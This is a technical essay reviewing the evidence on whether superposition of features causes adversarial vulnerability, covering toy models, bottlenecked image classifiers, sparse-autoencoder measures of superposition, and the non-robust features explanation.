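$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Without superposition, the row of $W^\top W$ that reconstructs the first feature is $(1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. With superposition, the row has small non-zero entries after the 1, and each of them gives an attacker another input to exploit. *Toy Models of Superposition* measures superposition as the sum of the squared entries of $W$ divided by the number of hidden dimensions. Each feature's column of $W$ has length about 1 if the feature is represented and near 0 if it isn't, so this ratio approximates the number of represented features per dimension.

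In "Toy Models of Superposition", vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The attacks had an L2 budget of 10% of the average input norm. Gradient descent struggled to find attacks on very sparse inputs, because the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time and then pass back no gradient. This problem, called gradient masking, can make a network look more robust than it is. To avoid it, the paper calculated the best linear attack on each feature and used the most harmful one.

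Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks, lowering the share of features active at a time from 100% to 10%. With the calculated attacks, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. But an attack chosen to damage one output may barely increase the total reconstruction error, so they used a different attack for their main results. They added a little noise to get around the masked gradients, then took one L2 gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a pronounced dip where the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs.

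In an antipodal pair, features A and B point in opposite directions along one dimension. With no bias, their readouts are $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$. If both are absent and an attacker raises A to 0.1, B's readout is −0.1 before the ReLU and 0 after it. Interference can therefore weaken an active feature, but it can't make an absent one appear. Each feature also has only one partner, so an attacker can't add up contributions from many others. In a pentagon, by contrast, each feature has a positive overlap of about 0.31 with each of two neighbours.

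This probably explains much of the dip, though Gorton and Lewis do not settle on a cause. Antipodal pairs hold two features per dimension, and Elhage and colleagues found that networks stay near that number over a wide range of sparsity. Vulnerability therefore dropped where the number of features per dimension did not, which makes that number an incomplete guide to vulnerability even in the toy networks that best support the hypothesis.

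### Did superposition cause the change?

These experiments varied superposition by changing sparsity, which also changes the data. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this and argue that it should bias the result against them, because sparse data should make a network look more robust. With fewer active features, fewer ReLUs pass the attack on. The attack budget also shrinks, because it is a tenth of the average input norm. For 100 features with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it falls from about 0.58 when all are active to about 0.18 when a tenth are. Their argument is plausible, but it covers only the direction of two known effects and can't rule out others.

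They therefore used adversarial training to try to change superposition while holding sparsity fixed. They trained new networks for 150,000 steps on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension than standard networks and were less vulnerable. In one comparison, the average interference between features in the standard network was about twice that in the adversarially trained one.

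This removes the change in the data, but adversarial training can make a network robust in several ways at once. The robust networks were often more robust than their superposition predicted. If two networks with the same number of features per dimension differ in vulnerability, something else must explain why. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features make a network less vulnerable than others do, and the three-class examples support this. They also report that the arrangements in the robust networks looked strikingly similar to those in their standard counterparts, so any difference that matters may be hard to see.

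Another possibility is that adversarial training removes the features that are easiest to attack. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained networks of the same design at four levels of sparsity between 0.78 and 0.90. At every level, the adversarially trained network dropped more features than the standard one. Elimadi then strengthened 30 features by multiplying their values by 6 and weakened 70 by multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features each time, while standard training dropped none at the two highest sparsities.

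That clean split depends heavily on the chosen numbers. At a sparsity of 0.90, about three strong features are active on a typical input, each with a value near 6. The attack's budget, again a tenth of the average norm, is then about 0.9, more than four times a weak feature's maximum value. No network could reliably recover the weak features under such an attack. The first experiment, in which all features were equally strong, is better evidence that dropping occurs without such favorable numbers, but Elimadi chose the range of sparsity because the effect appeared there consistently.

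Dropping features matters for the claim that superposition causes vulnerability, because an attacker cannot exploit an input that doesn't affect the network's output. In the extreme case, a network with all its weights at zero has no superposition, and its output never changes. Adversarial training may therefore reduce vulnerability partly by making the network represent fewer features, and only partly by reducing interference among those that remain. Comparing networks that represent the same features in different arrangements could separate the two effects.

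Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, either. Elhage and colleagues had to increase the attack size to 80% of the input norm to eliminate superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which estimates superposition from SAE activations, reports that adversarial training can increase the number of features when a task is simple relative to the network's capacity.

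### Predicting attacks and their transfer

For the classification task, researchers can predict in more detail which inputs an attack will change and by how much. Stevinson and colleagues trained five networks of each size, all with accuracies above 95%, and attacked them using PGD with an L2 budget of 0.2. They compared each successful perturbation with the optimum from Proposition 1 by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. The averages were 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about 0. Adding a ReLU and a bias to the decoder did not change the results for the two larger sizes.

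These numbers are good evidence for the formula but weaker evidence for superposition. PGD follows the gradient, and Proposition 1 describes the gradient of a linear network, so we would expect the two to agree closely at any level of superposition. Random directions are also an easy comparison, because any perturbation that fools the network must lower a margin and so must point partly along the optimal perturbation for that pair of classes. Random perturbations that fool the network would be a stricter control.

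Attacks without access to gradients provide a more independent test of the theory. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions and a budget of 0.1, the similarity between the attack's direction and the predicted one was 0.97 for PGD, which uses gradients. It was 0.79 for SPSA, which estimates the gradient from changes in the output, and 0.55 for Square Attack, which searches using only the network's scores. Even Square Attack often moved in roughly the predicted direction, though the match was far from exact.

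The theory also predicts when an attack on one network will fool another. Proposition 2 says that two networks have the same optimal attacks if one is a rotated or reflected copy of the other. Let $Q$ be a matrix with $Q^\top Q = I$, and let the second network have the encoder $QW_e$ and class vectors $Qw_c$. Its attack direction is

$$(QW_e)^\top(Qw_t-Qw_s) = W_e^\top Q^\top Q(w_t-w_s) = g.$$

The same cancellation gives the two networks identical logits, so they compute the same function and would share all their errors anyway. The proposition by itself therefore explains little about transfer. Explaining transfer also requires knowing whether separately trained networks come close to this case.

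Stevinson and colleagues expected correlations in the data to determine how a network arranges its features. Features that are often active together should be arranged to interfere with each other as little as possible, so stronger correlations should leave fewer possible arrangements. In the first condition, the inputs were independent. In the second, each class had a partner that became active with it. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours were often active together. For each condition, they compared 45 pairs of networks trained from different seeds. They measured the similarity of each pair's arrangements by calculating the cosines between class vectors in each network and correlating the two sets.

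| Data | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% ± 5 |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% ± 18 |
| Ring | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% ± 11 |

The 5% result shows that networks can all solve the same task and still fail on different attacks, so accuracy on a shared task is not enough to explain transfer. But the three conditions differ in their data as well as in the networks' arrangements. The 18-point spread among the paired networks could be used to separate these two factors. If the pairs with the most similar arrangements also shared the most attacks, the data could not be responsible, because all the pairs had the same kind of data.

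### Is it superposition or a lack of capacity?

A narrower network might be fragile simply because it has less capacity. To test this, Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of classes at two bottleneck widths and measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly after an attack with a budget of 0.2. The number of classes is in brackets:

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions | 5 dimensions |
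|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% (2) | 92.0% (5) |
| 2 | 75.8% (4) | 87.2% (10) |
| 3 | 31.0% (6) | 59.0% (15) |
| 4 | 11.1% (8) | 33.5% (20) |

Robust accuracy falls as you read down each column, where the width stays fixed and superposition increases as classes are added. Adding classes also makes the task harder, because a close runner-up is more likely. But this can't explain most of the fall, because ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%. From the second row down, wider networks were more robust at the same ratio of classes to dimensions, so that ratio can't be the only influence.

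Another control kept one class vector orthogonal to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not perturb that class's inputs. Proposition 1 implies this result, but the experiment is still useful because changing one class's interference within a network produced the predicted change in the attack.

The most direct test is to remove the bottleneck by giving the network as many dimensions as classes. When Stevinson and colleagues did this, they found no successful adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tried. This result is guaranteed if the class vectors are orthogonal and equally long, because each logit is then proportional to that class's total, so any perturbation that changes the prediction also changes the correct answer.

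This is consistent with the top row of the table, where networks without a bottleneck have robust accuracies of 98.7% and 92.0% instead of 100%, because robust accuracy can fall without a successful adversarial example. A successful adversarial example must change the prediction while the class with the largest total stays the same. Robust accuracy also falls if the network was already wrong before the attack. If the original label counts as the right answer, it also falls whenever the attack changes the true class.

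However, the table's robust accuracy of 98.7% probably excludes attacks that change an input's true class, because these would be too common. Suppose each class has one value and only one of them is active. With a budget of 0.2, an attacker can lower that value by 0.14 and raise another by 0.14, which reverses any lead below 0.28. Active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the true class would change for 28% of these inputs. If these changes counted as errors, robust accuracy could not reach 98.7% unless the attack was far weaker than the optimal one.

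That leaves ordinary errors and imperfect training. Ordinary errors could account for the missing 1.3 points in the narrower network, but hardly for all 8 points in the wider one, since the networks' clean accuracy was above 95%. Some of the five-dimensional networks probably had real adversarial examples, perhaps because training left their class vectors not quite orthogonal. If so, the zero applies to the networks in that experiment, and a network with enough dimensions may still not use them perfectly.

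### Sufficient, but for what?

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked supports the claim that it isn't necessary, because the classifier was vulnerable even though it had no hidden layer where features could be superposed.

The experiments show that superposition can be enough to create adversarial examples, although it doesn't always do so. Three classes at 120 degrees are in superposition and have none. But compressing classes into fewer dimensions can create adversarial examples on a task that a network with enough dimensions could solve perfectly, even when the labels are exact and the network has only two linear layers. The arrangement of the class vectors then determines how large a perturbation the attacker needs. Interference is therefore a real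 mechanism that researchers should look for in larger networks, though Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much it contributes there.

The toy networks can't provide that estimate. Their attacker changes the evidence for each class directly, whereas an attacker of an image classifier changes pixels. The classifier's earlier layers limit which combinations of features those pixels can activate. A real classifier may also have weaknesses that the toy task leaves out. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, so interference could be present throughout a network and still contribute little to the attacks that succeed.

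## Is superposition the cause in ordinary image classifiers?

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real image classifier, so researchers can't calculate its interference as they can for a toy network. Stevinson and colleagues studied the class vectors, which turn the last hidden layer into logits and are the only set of directions that anyone can read straight from the weights. Two other groups used sparse autoencoders to estimate how much superposition the hidden layers contain, and they disagree about how adversarial training changes it.

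### Two profiles of one attack

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They used a ResNet-50 for STL-10, which has ten classes but too few labelled images to train a transformer. Just before the output, they inserted a two-layer linear bottleneck like the one in their toy task. It compresses the network's summary of the image to a vector $h$ of $m$ numbers, then computes the $k$ logits as $z = Wh$, where the rows of $W$ are the class vectors $w_c$.

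For an attack from class $s$ to class $t$ with perturbation $\delta$, they compared two lists that each contain one number per class:

$$r_c = w_c^\top(w_t-w_s), \qquad a_c = g_c^\top\delta, \quad\text{where } g_c = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}.$$

The latent profile $r$, which depends only on the weights, measures how far each class vector points along the direction from $s$ to $t$. The input profile $a$ estimates how much the perturbation raised each logit, using that logit's gradient. If interference shapes the attack, the logits of classes other than $s$ and $t$ should change as $r$ predicts. In one example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the horse logit and raised the ship logit. Stevinson and colleagues left $s$ and $t$ out of the comparison because an attack changes those two logits by design.

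The table gives the correlation between the two profiles, averaged over successful attacks with an L-infinity budget of 2/255:

| Dataset | $m/k = 0.2$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

As predicted, the correlation fell in every row as the bottleneck widened. It fell in other architectures too. On CIFAR-10 it went from 0.80 to 0.33 for ResNet-50 and from 0.70 to 0.15 for MLP-Mixer, a network with neither convolutions nor attention. The transformer's clean accuracy rose from 58.7% to 89.3% as its bottleneck widened, but ResNet-50's stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%, so the trend can't be a side effect of poor accuracy in the narrowest networks.

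Ordinary classifiers have no such bottleneck, so Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers without one, using increasing amounts of weight decay, which penalises large weights. More weight decay made the representation use fewer of its 384 dimensions. The number of principal components needed to explain 95% of its variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers suggest that standard regularisation may create adversarial vulnerability by accident.

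### How much follows from the chain rule?

The calculation that follows is not in their paper. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the last hidden layer, the matrix of derivatives of each entry of $h$ with respect to each pixel value. By the chain rule, the gradient of logit $c$ is $g_c = J^\top w_c$. A small gradient step that raises the logit of $t$ relative to that of $s$ is $\delta = \eta J^\top(w_t-w_s)$, where $\eta$ sets its size. Therefore

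$$a = WJ\delta = \eta\,WJJ^\top(w_t-w_s), \qquad r = W(w_t-w_s).$$

The profiles differ only by the matrix $JJ^\top$ and the constant $\eta$. If changes to the pixels can move $h$ equally easily in every direction, $JJ^\top$ is a multiple of the identity. The correlation is then exactly 1 for any class vectors, as long as $r$ varies between classes. So the correlation mainly measures how evenly the pixels control the bottleneck.

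For CIFAR-10 at $m = 2$, the correlation can be high even if the bottleneck is much more sensitive to the pixels in one direction than in another. If the ten class vectors point in evenly spaced directions in a plane, the correlation is roughly the cosine of the angle by which $JJ^\top$ turns $w_t-w_s$. $JJ^\top$ can't turn a direction by more than 90 degrees, and a random turn within that limit gives an average correlation of about 0.64. If the bottleneck is twice as sensitive in one direction as in the perpendicular one, the average is about 0.90, close to the reported 0.89.

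In higher dimensions, the limit on the angle guarantees much less. At $m = 20$, random turns would give an average below 0.2, whereas the CIFAR-100 networks reached 0.61. The algebra doesn't force a deep network to respond so evenly, so this is a real finding about the Jacobian. It doesn't show that overlap between class vectors made the attacks succeed.

PGD takes many steps, and under an L-infinity budget it uses only the signs of the gradient, so the formula is approximate. It should fit best for small budgets. When the budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.78 at $m = 2$, as expected, but rose from 0.16 to 0.30 at $m = 10$, which the formula does not explain.

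The fall in correlation as the bottleneck widens has a simple explanation too. Stevinson and colleagues measured interference as the average absolute cosine between class vectors. For the CIFAR-10 transformers it was 0.61 at $m = 2$, and ten evenly spaced directions in a plane give the same value. At $m = 10$ it was 0.12. Ten vectors in ten dimensions can spread out until every pair has a cosine of −1/9, or about −0.11, so the trained networks were probably close to that arrangement. If they had reached it exactly, with class vectors of length 1, then for every class other than $s$ and $t$

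$$r_c = -\tfrac19 - \left(-\tfrac19\right) = 0.$$

The latent profile would be flat, and the input profile would have nothing to correlate with. The correlation would therefore drop even if attacks worked the same way at every width. CIFAR-100 fits this account. At $m = 100$ its average absolute cosine was 0.06, well above the 0.01 of a perfectly even arrangement, so $r$ still varied between classes and the correlation stayed at 0.34. In the weight-decay experiment, the correlation jumped from 0.40 to 0.68 when the estimated dimension fell from ten to nine, the smallest number of dimensions in which ten class vectors can all be equally far apart.

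The prediction may still be correct, but the chain rule predicts the same correlations without any assumption about what makes the network vulnerable. The correlations therefore can't show whether superposition is the cause.

The profiles also mean something different in an image classifier than in the toy task. In the toy task, each class has its own inputs, and an attacker gains by changing the inputs of a third class. In an image classifier, a small perturbation changes the difference between the target and source logits by $(w_t-w_s)^\top J\delta$, which contains no other class vector. When the prediction changes from truck to car, the horse and ship logits change because $h$ has moved, but their changes may contribute nothing to the error.

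The overlap between class vectors can change without changing what the classifier computes. Both layers of the bottleneck are linear, so only their product affects the logits. Suppose two class vectors in a plane are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, which are orthogonal. If we double the first entry of every class vector and halve the first number that the encoder produces, the logits and the attacks stay the same for every image. But the two vectors are now $(2,1)$ and $(-2,1)$, with a cosine of −0.6. With fewer dimensions than classes, some overlap must remain, but this rescaling can still change its pattern.

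Training doesn't pick between these versions at random, because weight decay favours some of them, and the learned cosines carry information. Across seeds, the pattern of cosines in the CIFAR-10 transformers correlated at 0.99 for $m = 2$ and 0.80 for $m = 10$, and similar classes, such as cat and dog, ended up close together. But if rewriting the weights can change the overlap between class vectors without changing any errors, then measuring that overlap gives only weak evidence about what causes the errors.

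### Less interference, similar vulnerability

A more direct question is whether networks with less interference resist attacks better. Stevinson and colleagues measured the CIFAR-10 transformers' accuracy under PGD with a budget of 2/255 and on images with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as blur and noise. The last column is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, which gives the share of correctly classified images that stayed correctly classified under attack, assuming that no attack corrected an error.

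| $m$ | Average absolute cosine | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | Survived the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 15.3% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 15.5% |

They use these figures to answer the objection that narrow networks are fragile merely because they have less capacity. Accuracy on corrupted images rose and fell with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. They argue that if a lack of capacity caused both kinds of failure, both should have worsened together. They take the difference as a sign of a more specific, geometric mechanism.

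The same figures are also evidence against that mechanism. Interference fell about fivefold, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points. Among images that the networks classified correctly, a slightly smaller share stayed correct under attack when interference was low. The contrast with corruption is also weaker than it looks, because accuracy on corrupted images was between 85% and 87% of clean accuracy at every width. After adjusting for clean accuracy, neither kind of robustness depended much on the bottleneck.

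The result at $m = 10$ is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that crowded class vectors cause the vulnerability. Those class vectors were nearly evenly spread, so interference cancels when the network compares logits, as it does with three classes at 120 degrees. The attack still succeeded on about 85% of correctly classified images. Interference in earlier layers might be responsible, but one can't tell from the class vectors.

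The attack may have been too strong to show a difference, because nearly every network fails when the budget is large enough. The network at $m = 2$ also classified fewer images correctly, and those may have been the easiest ones, which would raise its survival rate. Measuring the smallest perturbation that fools each network, on images that all of them classify correctly, would address both problems. The ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-100 would be especially suitable for this test, because their clean accuracy was about 83% at every width while their average absolute cosine fell from 0.16 to 0.05.

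Similarly, the weight-decay experiment doesn't show that stronger weight decay made the networks more vulnerable, because Stevinson and colleagues report the correlation between profiles for those networks but not their accuracy under attack.

### Do robust networks contain less superposition?

Gorton and Lewis looked at the hidden layers instead. They took publicly available ResNet18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, either normally or against attacks with an L2 budget of 1, 3 or 5, and trained TopK SAEs with 8, 16 or 32 active latents on the activations of each. For a given number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks with less error.

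Gorton and Lewis infer that robust networks contain less superposition. More superposition in a layer of fixed size means more features for the SAE to learn and more features active on each image. It also makes similar combinations of features harder to tell apart. These effects should all raise the SAE's error, and they say that they know of no other change that would lower the error.

One candidate is the number of features active at once, which can change without any superposition. Suppose a layer has four neurons and four orthogonal features. In a standard network, each image activates the same three features at independently varying strengths. An SAE limited to two active latents per image can't reproduce these activations exactly. In a robust version, each image activates only two of the four features, so the same kind of SAE can reproduce them exactly. The robust network therefore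 gives a lower loss even though neither network has any superposition.

Another possible explanation is the distribution of variance. If most of a robust network's activation varies along a few directions, an SAE can reproduce it well with a few latents, no matter how the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations before training the SAEs, which removes differences in overall scale but not correlations between channels. More generally, Barez and colleagues caution that dictionary learning can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

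Gorton and Lewis argue that their hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, even if someone can explain it differently afterwards. That is fair, but a prediction distinguishes between two explanations only if they imply different outcomes, and both candidates would also produce a lower loss.

They also say that the four stages of ResNet-18 produce 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, but the standard ResNet-18 produces 64, 128, 256 and 512. The larger numbers belong to ResNet-50. Stevinson and colleagues give 512 dimensions for the final representation of ResNet-18 and 2,048 for that of ResNet-50. Either the description is wrong or the experiment used a different network. The comparison between robust and standard versions holds in both cases, as long as all the networks had the same architecture. But the widths matter for any claim about features per dimension and for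 comparisons with other work on ResNet-18.

### Counting effective features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* measures superposition by how widely a layer spreads its activation over the latents of an SAE. For each latent $i$, the researchers add up its activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives its share, $p_i$. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

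$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons. A $\psi$ above 1 counts as superposition.

Suppose an SAE has four latents with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is

$$-0.7\ln 0.7 - 3\times 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94,$$

so $F = e^{0.94} \approx 2.6$. If the shares change to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the entropy rises to 1.33 and $F$ to about 3.8. With equal shares, $F$ would be exactly 4. In a layer of two neurons, the change from the uneven shares to the less uneven ones would raise $\psi$ from 1.3 to 1.9, although the SAE has the same four latents with the same directions.

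$F$ doesn't depend on the latents' directions. Four equally active latents give $F = 4$ whether they form two antipodal pairs, which interfere little, or all point in almost the same direction, which makes them hard to distinguish. An increase in $F$ therefore doesn't necessarily mean more interference.

To check the measure, the researchers applied it to 100 toy networks whose weights they could inspect. Values of $F$ computed from SAE activations correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the weights. In another small network, $F$ levelled off as they enlarged the SAE's dictionary, provided the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, $F$ kept growing because the SAE split features into ever finer pieces. They recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal count.

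They then trained networks against PGD attacks and found no general decrease in the number of effective features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to 50% in the early layers, changed little in the middle layers and grew up to fourfold in the late layers. The growth in the late layers disappeared when they cut the network to a quarter of its width. In single-layer networks trained on handwritten digits from MNIST, adversarial training reduced the number when the layer was narrow and raised it when the layer was wide. Harder tasks shifted the effect towards reduction.

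They describe two regimes. A network with spare capacity resists attacks by adding features, while one with scarce capacity drops some. Their abstract says that the first pattern contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, but $F$ is not enough to support that claim. A network could gain features and still become less vulnerable if it arranged them to interfere less, and $F$ would not show that change in interference.

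The size of the dictionary suggests another problem for both sides. Each SAE had four latents per neuron, so $\psi$ can't exceed 4. A layer in which $F$ grew fourfold must therefore have started with a $\psi$ of at most 1. By the measure's definition, that layer of the standard network had no superposition, although the network was presumably vulnerable. Either superposition in that layer did not make the network vulnerable, or the measure failed to detect the superposition. The researchers' warning about absolute counts makes the second a serious possibility.

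### Can both findings be right?

The two studies differ in almost every setting that could affect the answer:

| | Gorton and Lewis | *Superposition as Lossy Compression* |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes (ResNet-18 results) |
| Adversarial training | L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5 | PGD, apparently L-infinity, with stated budgets of 0.1 to 0.3 |
| SAE | TopK with 8, 16 or 32 latents | L1 penalty of 0.1, same weights in encoder and decoder |
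| Latents per neuron | 8 | 4 |
| Proxy | Reconstruction error at a fixed number of active latents | Spread of activation over all latents |
| Result in robust networks | Lower error | Fewer effective features in early layers, more in late ones |

The proxies alone could produce the disagreement. In the example with four orthogonal features, the standard network uses three of them and the robust one uses all four, two at a time. If the features in use have equal shares, $F$ rises from 3 to 4 while the error of an SAE with two latents falls. Gorton and Lewis would infer less superposition, and the entropy measure would indicate more effective features, though neither network has any superposition.

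The datasets are another plausible reason. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so a network of similar size has less spare capacity. According to the account in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, adversarial training should then reduce the number of features, which agrees with what Gorton and Lewis infer. But the account is hard to test without a way to predict how much capacity a task needs.

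With a fixed sparsity penalty $\lambda$, the scale of the activations could affect $F$. For a single latent with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of $a$, the SAE minimises $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, so it sets $z$ to $a-\lambda/2$, or to zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a feature of strength 0.04 is set to zero. If adversarial training doubled all the activations, the same feature would have strength 0.08 and $z$ would be 0.03, so $F$ would rise even though only the scale had changed. Gorton and Lewis's standardisation guards against this. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* does not mention a similar step, so a change of scale in the late layers could account for part of the growth in $F$ there.

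The norm is a less likely explanation. In the toy calculation, many small overlaps help an attacker with an L-infinity budget more than one with an L2 budget. Training against L-infinity attacks should therefore put more pressure on a network to reduce superposition, but the growth appeared in the study that seems to have used those attacks.

The budgets are difficult to compare. An L2 budget of 5 on a 224 by 224 colour image changes each value by about 0.013 if the attacker spreads it evenly. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* gives budgets of up to 0.3, but its CIFAR-10 attack takes ten steps of 2/255, which can't move a value by more than 0.08 from its starting point. The slopes it reports for ResNet-18 also suggest smaller budgets. For the widest network, the number of features increased by nearly 80 times the original number per unit of budget. At a budget of 0.3, that would add 24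 times the original number, but the largest growth the paper describes is fourfold. The actual CIFAR-10 budgets were probably a few hundredths.

Applying both proxies to both sets of networks, with activations on the same scale, would resolve much of the conflict. If $F$ also fell in the robust ImageNet networks, the task would more likely explain the conflict. If $F$ rose while reconstruction error fell, the proxies would be measuring different things, and at least one would be a poor guide to superposition.

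### The missing experiment

Even if studies agreed on how adversarial training affects superposition, they wouldn't establish whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability in ordinary image classifiers. Gorton and Lewis used adversarial training to change robustness and then estimated superposition. Adversarial training can make a network robust in several ways at once, so their result can't show that reducing superposition makes it robust. They acknowledge this and say they had no way to control superposition in real models.

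Stevinson and colleagues changed the overlap directly, but they did so by widening or narrowing the bottleneck. Their strongest control gives a toy network as many dimensions as classes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* objects that this changes the network's capacity and does not remove overlap from a trained network of fixed width.

An experiment that changed superposition alone would need to:

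1. keep the architecture, the width and the training data the same, and train on clean images only;
2. push the feature directions in one layer towards more or less overlap, in several steps;
3. confirm that the overlap changed, while clean accuracy and the set of represented features did not;
4. measure the smallest perturbation that fools each network, and include attacks that don't use gradients, in case the change merely hides them;
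5. repeat everything with a constraint that restricts training to a similar degree but leaves the overlap alone.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because a network trained to reduce overlap might simply drop features, as Elimadi's toy networks did under adversarial training. To rule this out, researchers would need to know which features the layer represents, but SAEs trained with different seeds learn different sets of features.

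Working with class vectors avoids that difficulty, but the linear layer before them can undo a change in their overlap. A network has much less freedom to undo such a change in a hidden layer followed by a ReLU, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

As a compromise, researchers could add a set of known artificial patterns to photographs, make the correct label depend partly on them, and train one layer to represent each pattern along a direction chosen in advance. The directions would overlap strongly in one network and as little as possible in another, with the same number of patterns, the same width and the same images. If smaller perturbations fooled the first network, that would be direct evidence that interference makes a real image classifier more vulnerable. The experiment would not show how much interference contributes to the vulnerability of an ordinary network, because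 nobody chooses that network's feature directions.

No published study seems to have changed superposition alone in a real network. In September 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* still listed as an open question whether researchers can reduce overlap at fixed capacity and improve robustness without harming task performance. Elimadi, writing a month earlier, studied only toy networks and named real ones as the next step. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* proposes limiting superposition through the architecture, for example with softmax linear units, an alternative to the usual activation function, and then measuring robustness. Barez and colleagues also describe architectural changes that treat superposition as a design choice. Such changes would test the hypothesis more directly than adversarial training does, though a new activation function also changes the gradients that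 attacks follow.

Stevinson and colleagues already have networks that would allow a smaller test. They fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on millions of other images, and it reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its class vectors were about equally spaced, but their order differed for each seed. The networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged their classes in nearly the same order every time. If shared arrangements explain why attacks transfer, attacks should transfer less often between the fine-tuned networks than between the CIFAR-10-only networks at the same bottleneck width. The fine-tuned networks also share their pretrained weights, which should make transfer easier, so a low transfer rate between them would be strong evidence that the arrangement affects transfer.

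## Which other explanations fit the same facts?

Several older accounts of adversarial vulnerability explain many of the same observations without superposition. According to the best known, which focuses on the training images rather than the network's layers, attacks exploit faint patterns that really do help to classify images.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use "feature" for any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, whether or not a network represents it as a direction. For two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and features scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, a feature is useful if

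$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0,$$

and robustly useful if this still holds after the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on clean images but fails this stricter condition.

For example, suppose an image of class $y = \pm 1$ consists of two numbers, a visible shape $x_1 = y$ and a faint texture $x_2 = 0.01y$. A network computes $x_1 + 100x_2$ and outputs the sign. An image of class +1 scores 2. If an attacker lowers the texture by 0.03, the score falls to −1, although the shape does not change. The texture is a non-robust feature, while the shape is robust because a change of 0.03 hardly affects it.

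To test whether real attacks exploit such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues:

1. trained a standard network on ordinary images;
2. attacked each training image so that this network assigned it to a chosen target class;
3. labelled the attacked image with the target class, which looks wrong to a person;
4. trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

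They chose the target either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the true class. The new networks' accuracy on clean test images was:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is lower than the random-target result but is better evidence. With random targets, an attack can add a faint trace of the target's visible features, and since nothing else in the image predicts the label, the new network may learn from that trace. With fixed targets, a network that learns from the visible content will give the wrong answer on clean images. In the two-number example, the attacked image is $(1, -0.02)$ and its new label is −1. A network that learns from the shape will misclassify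 every clean image, while one that learns from the texture will classify them all correctly.

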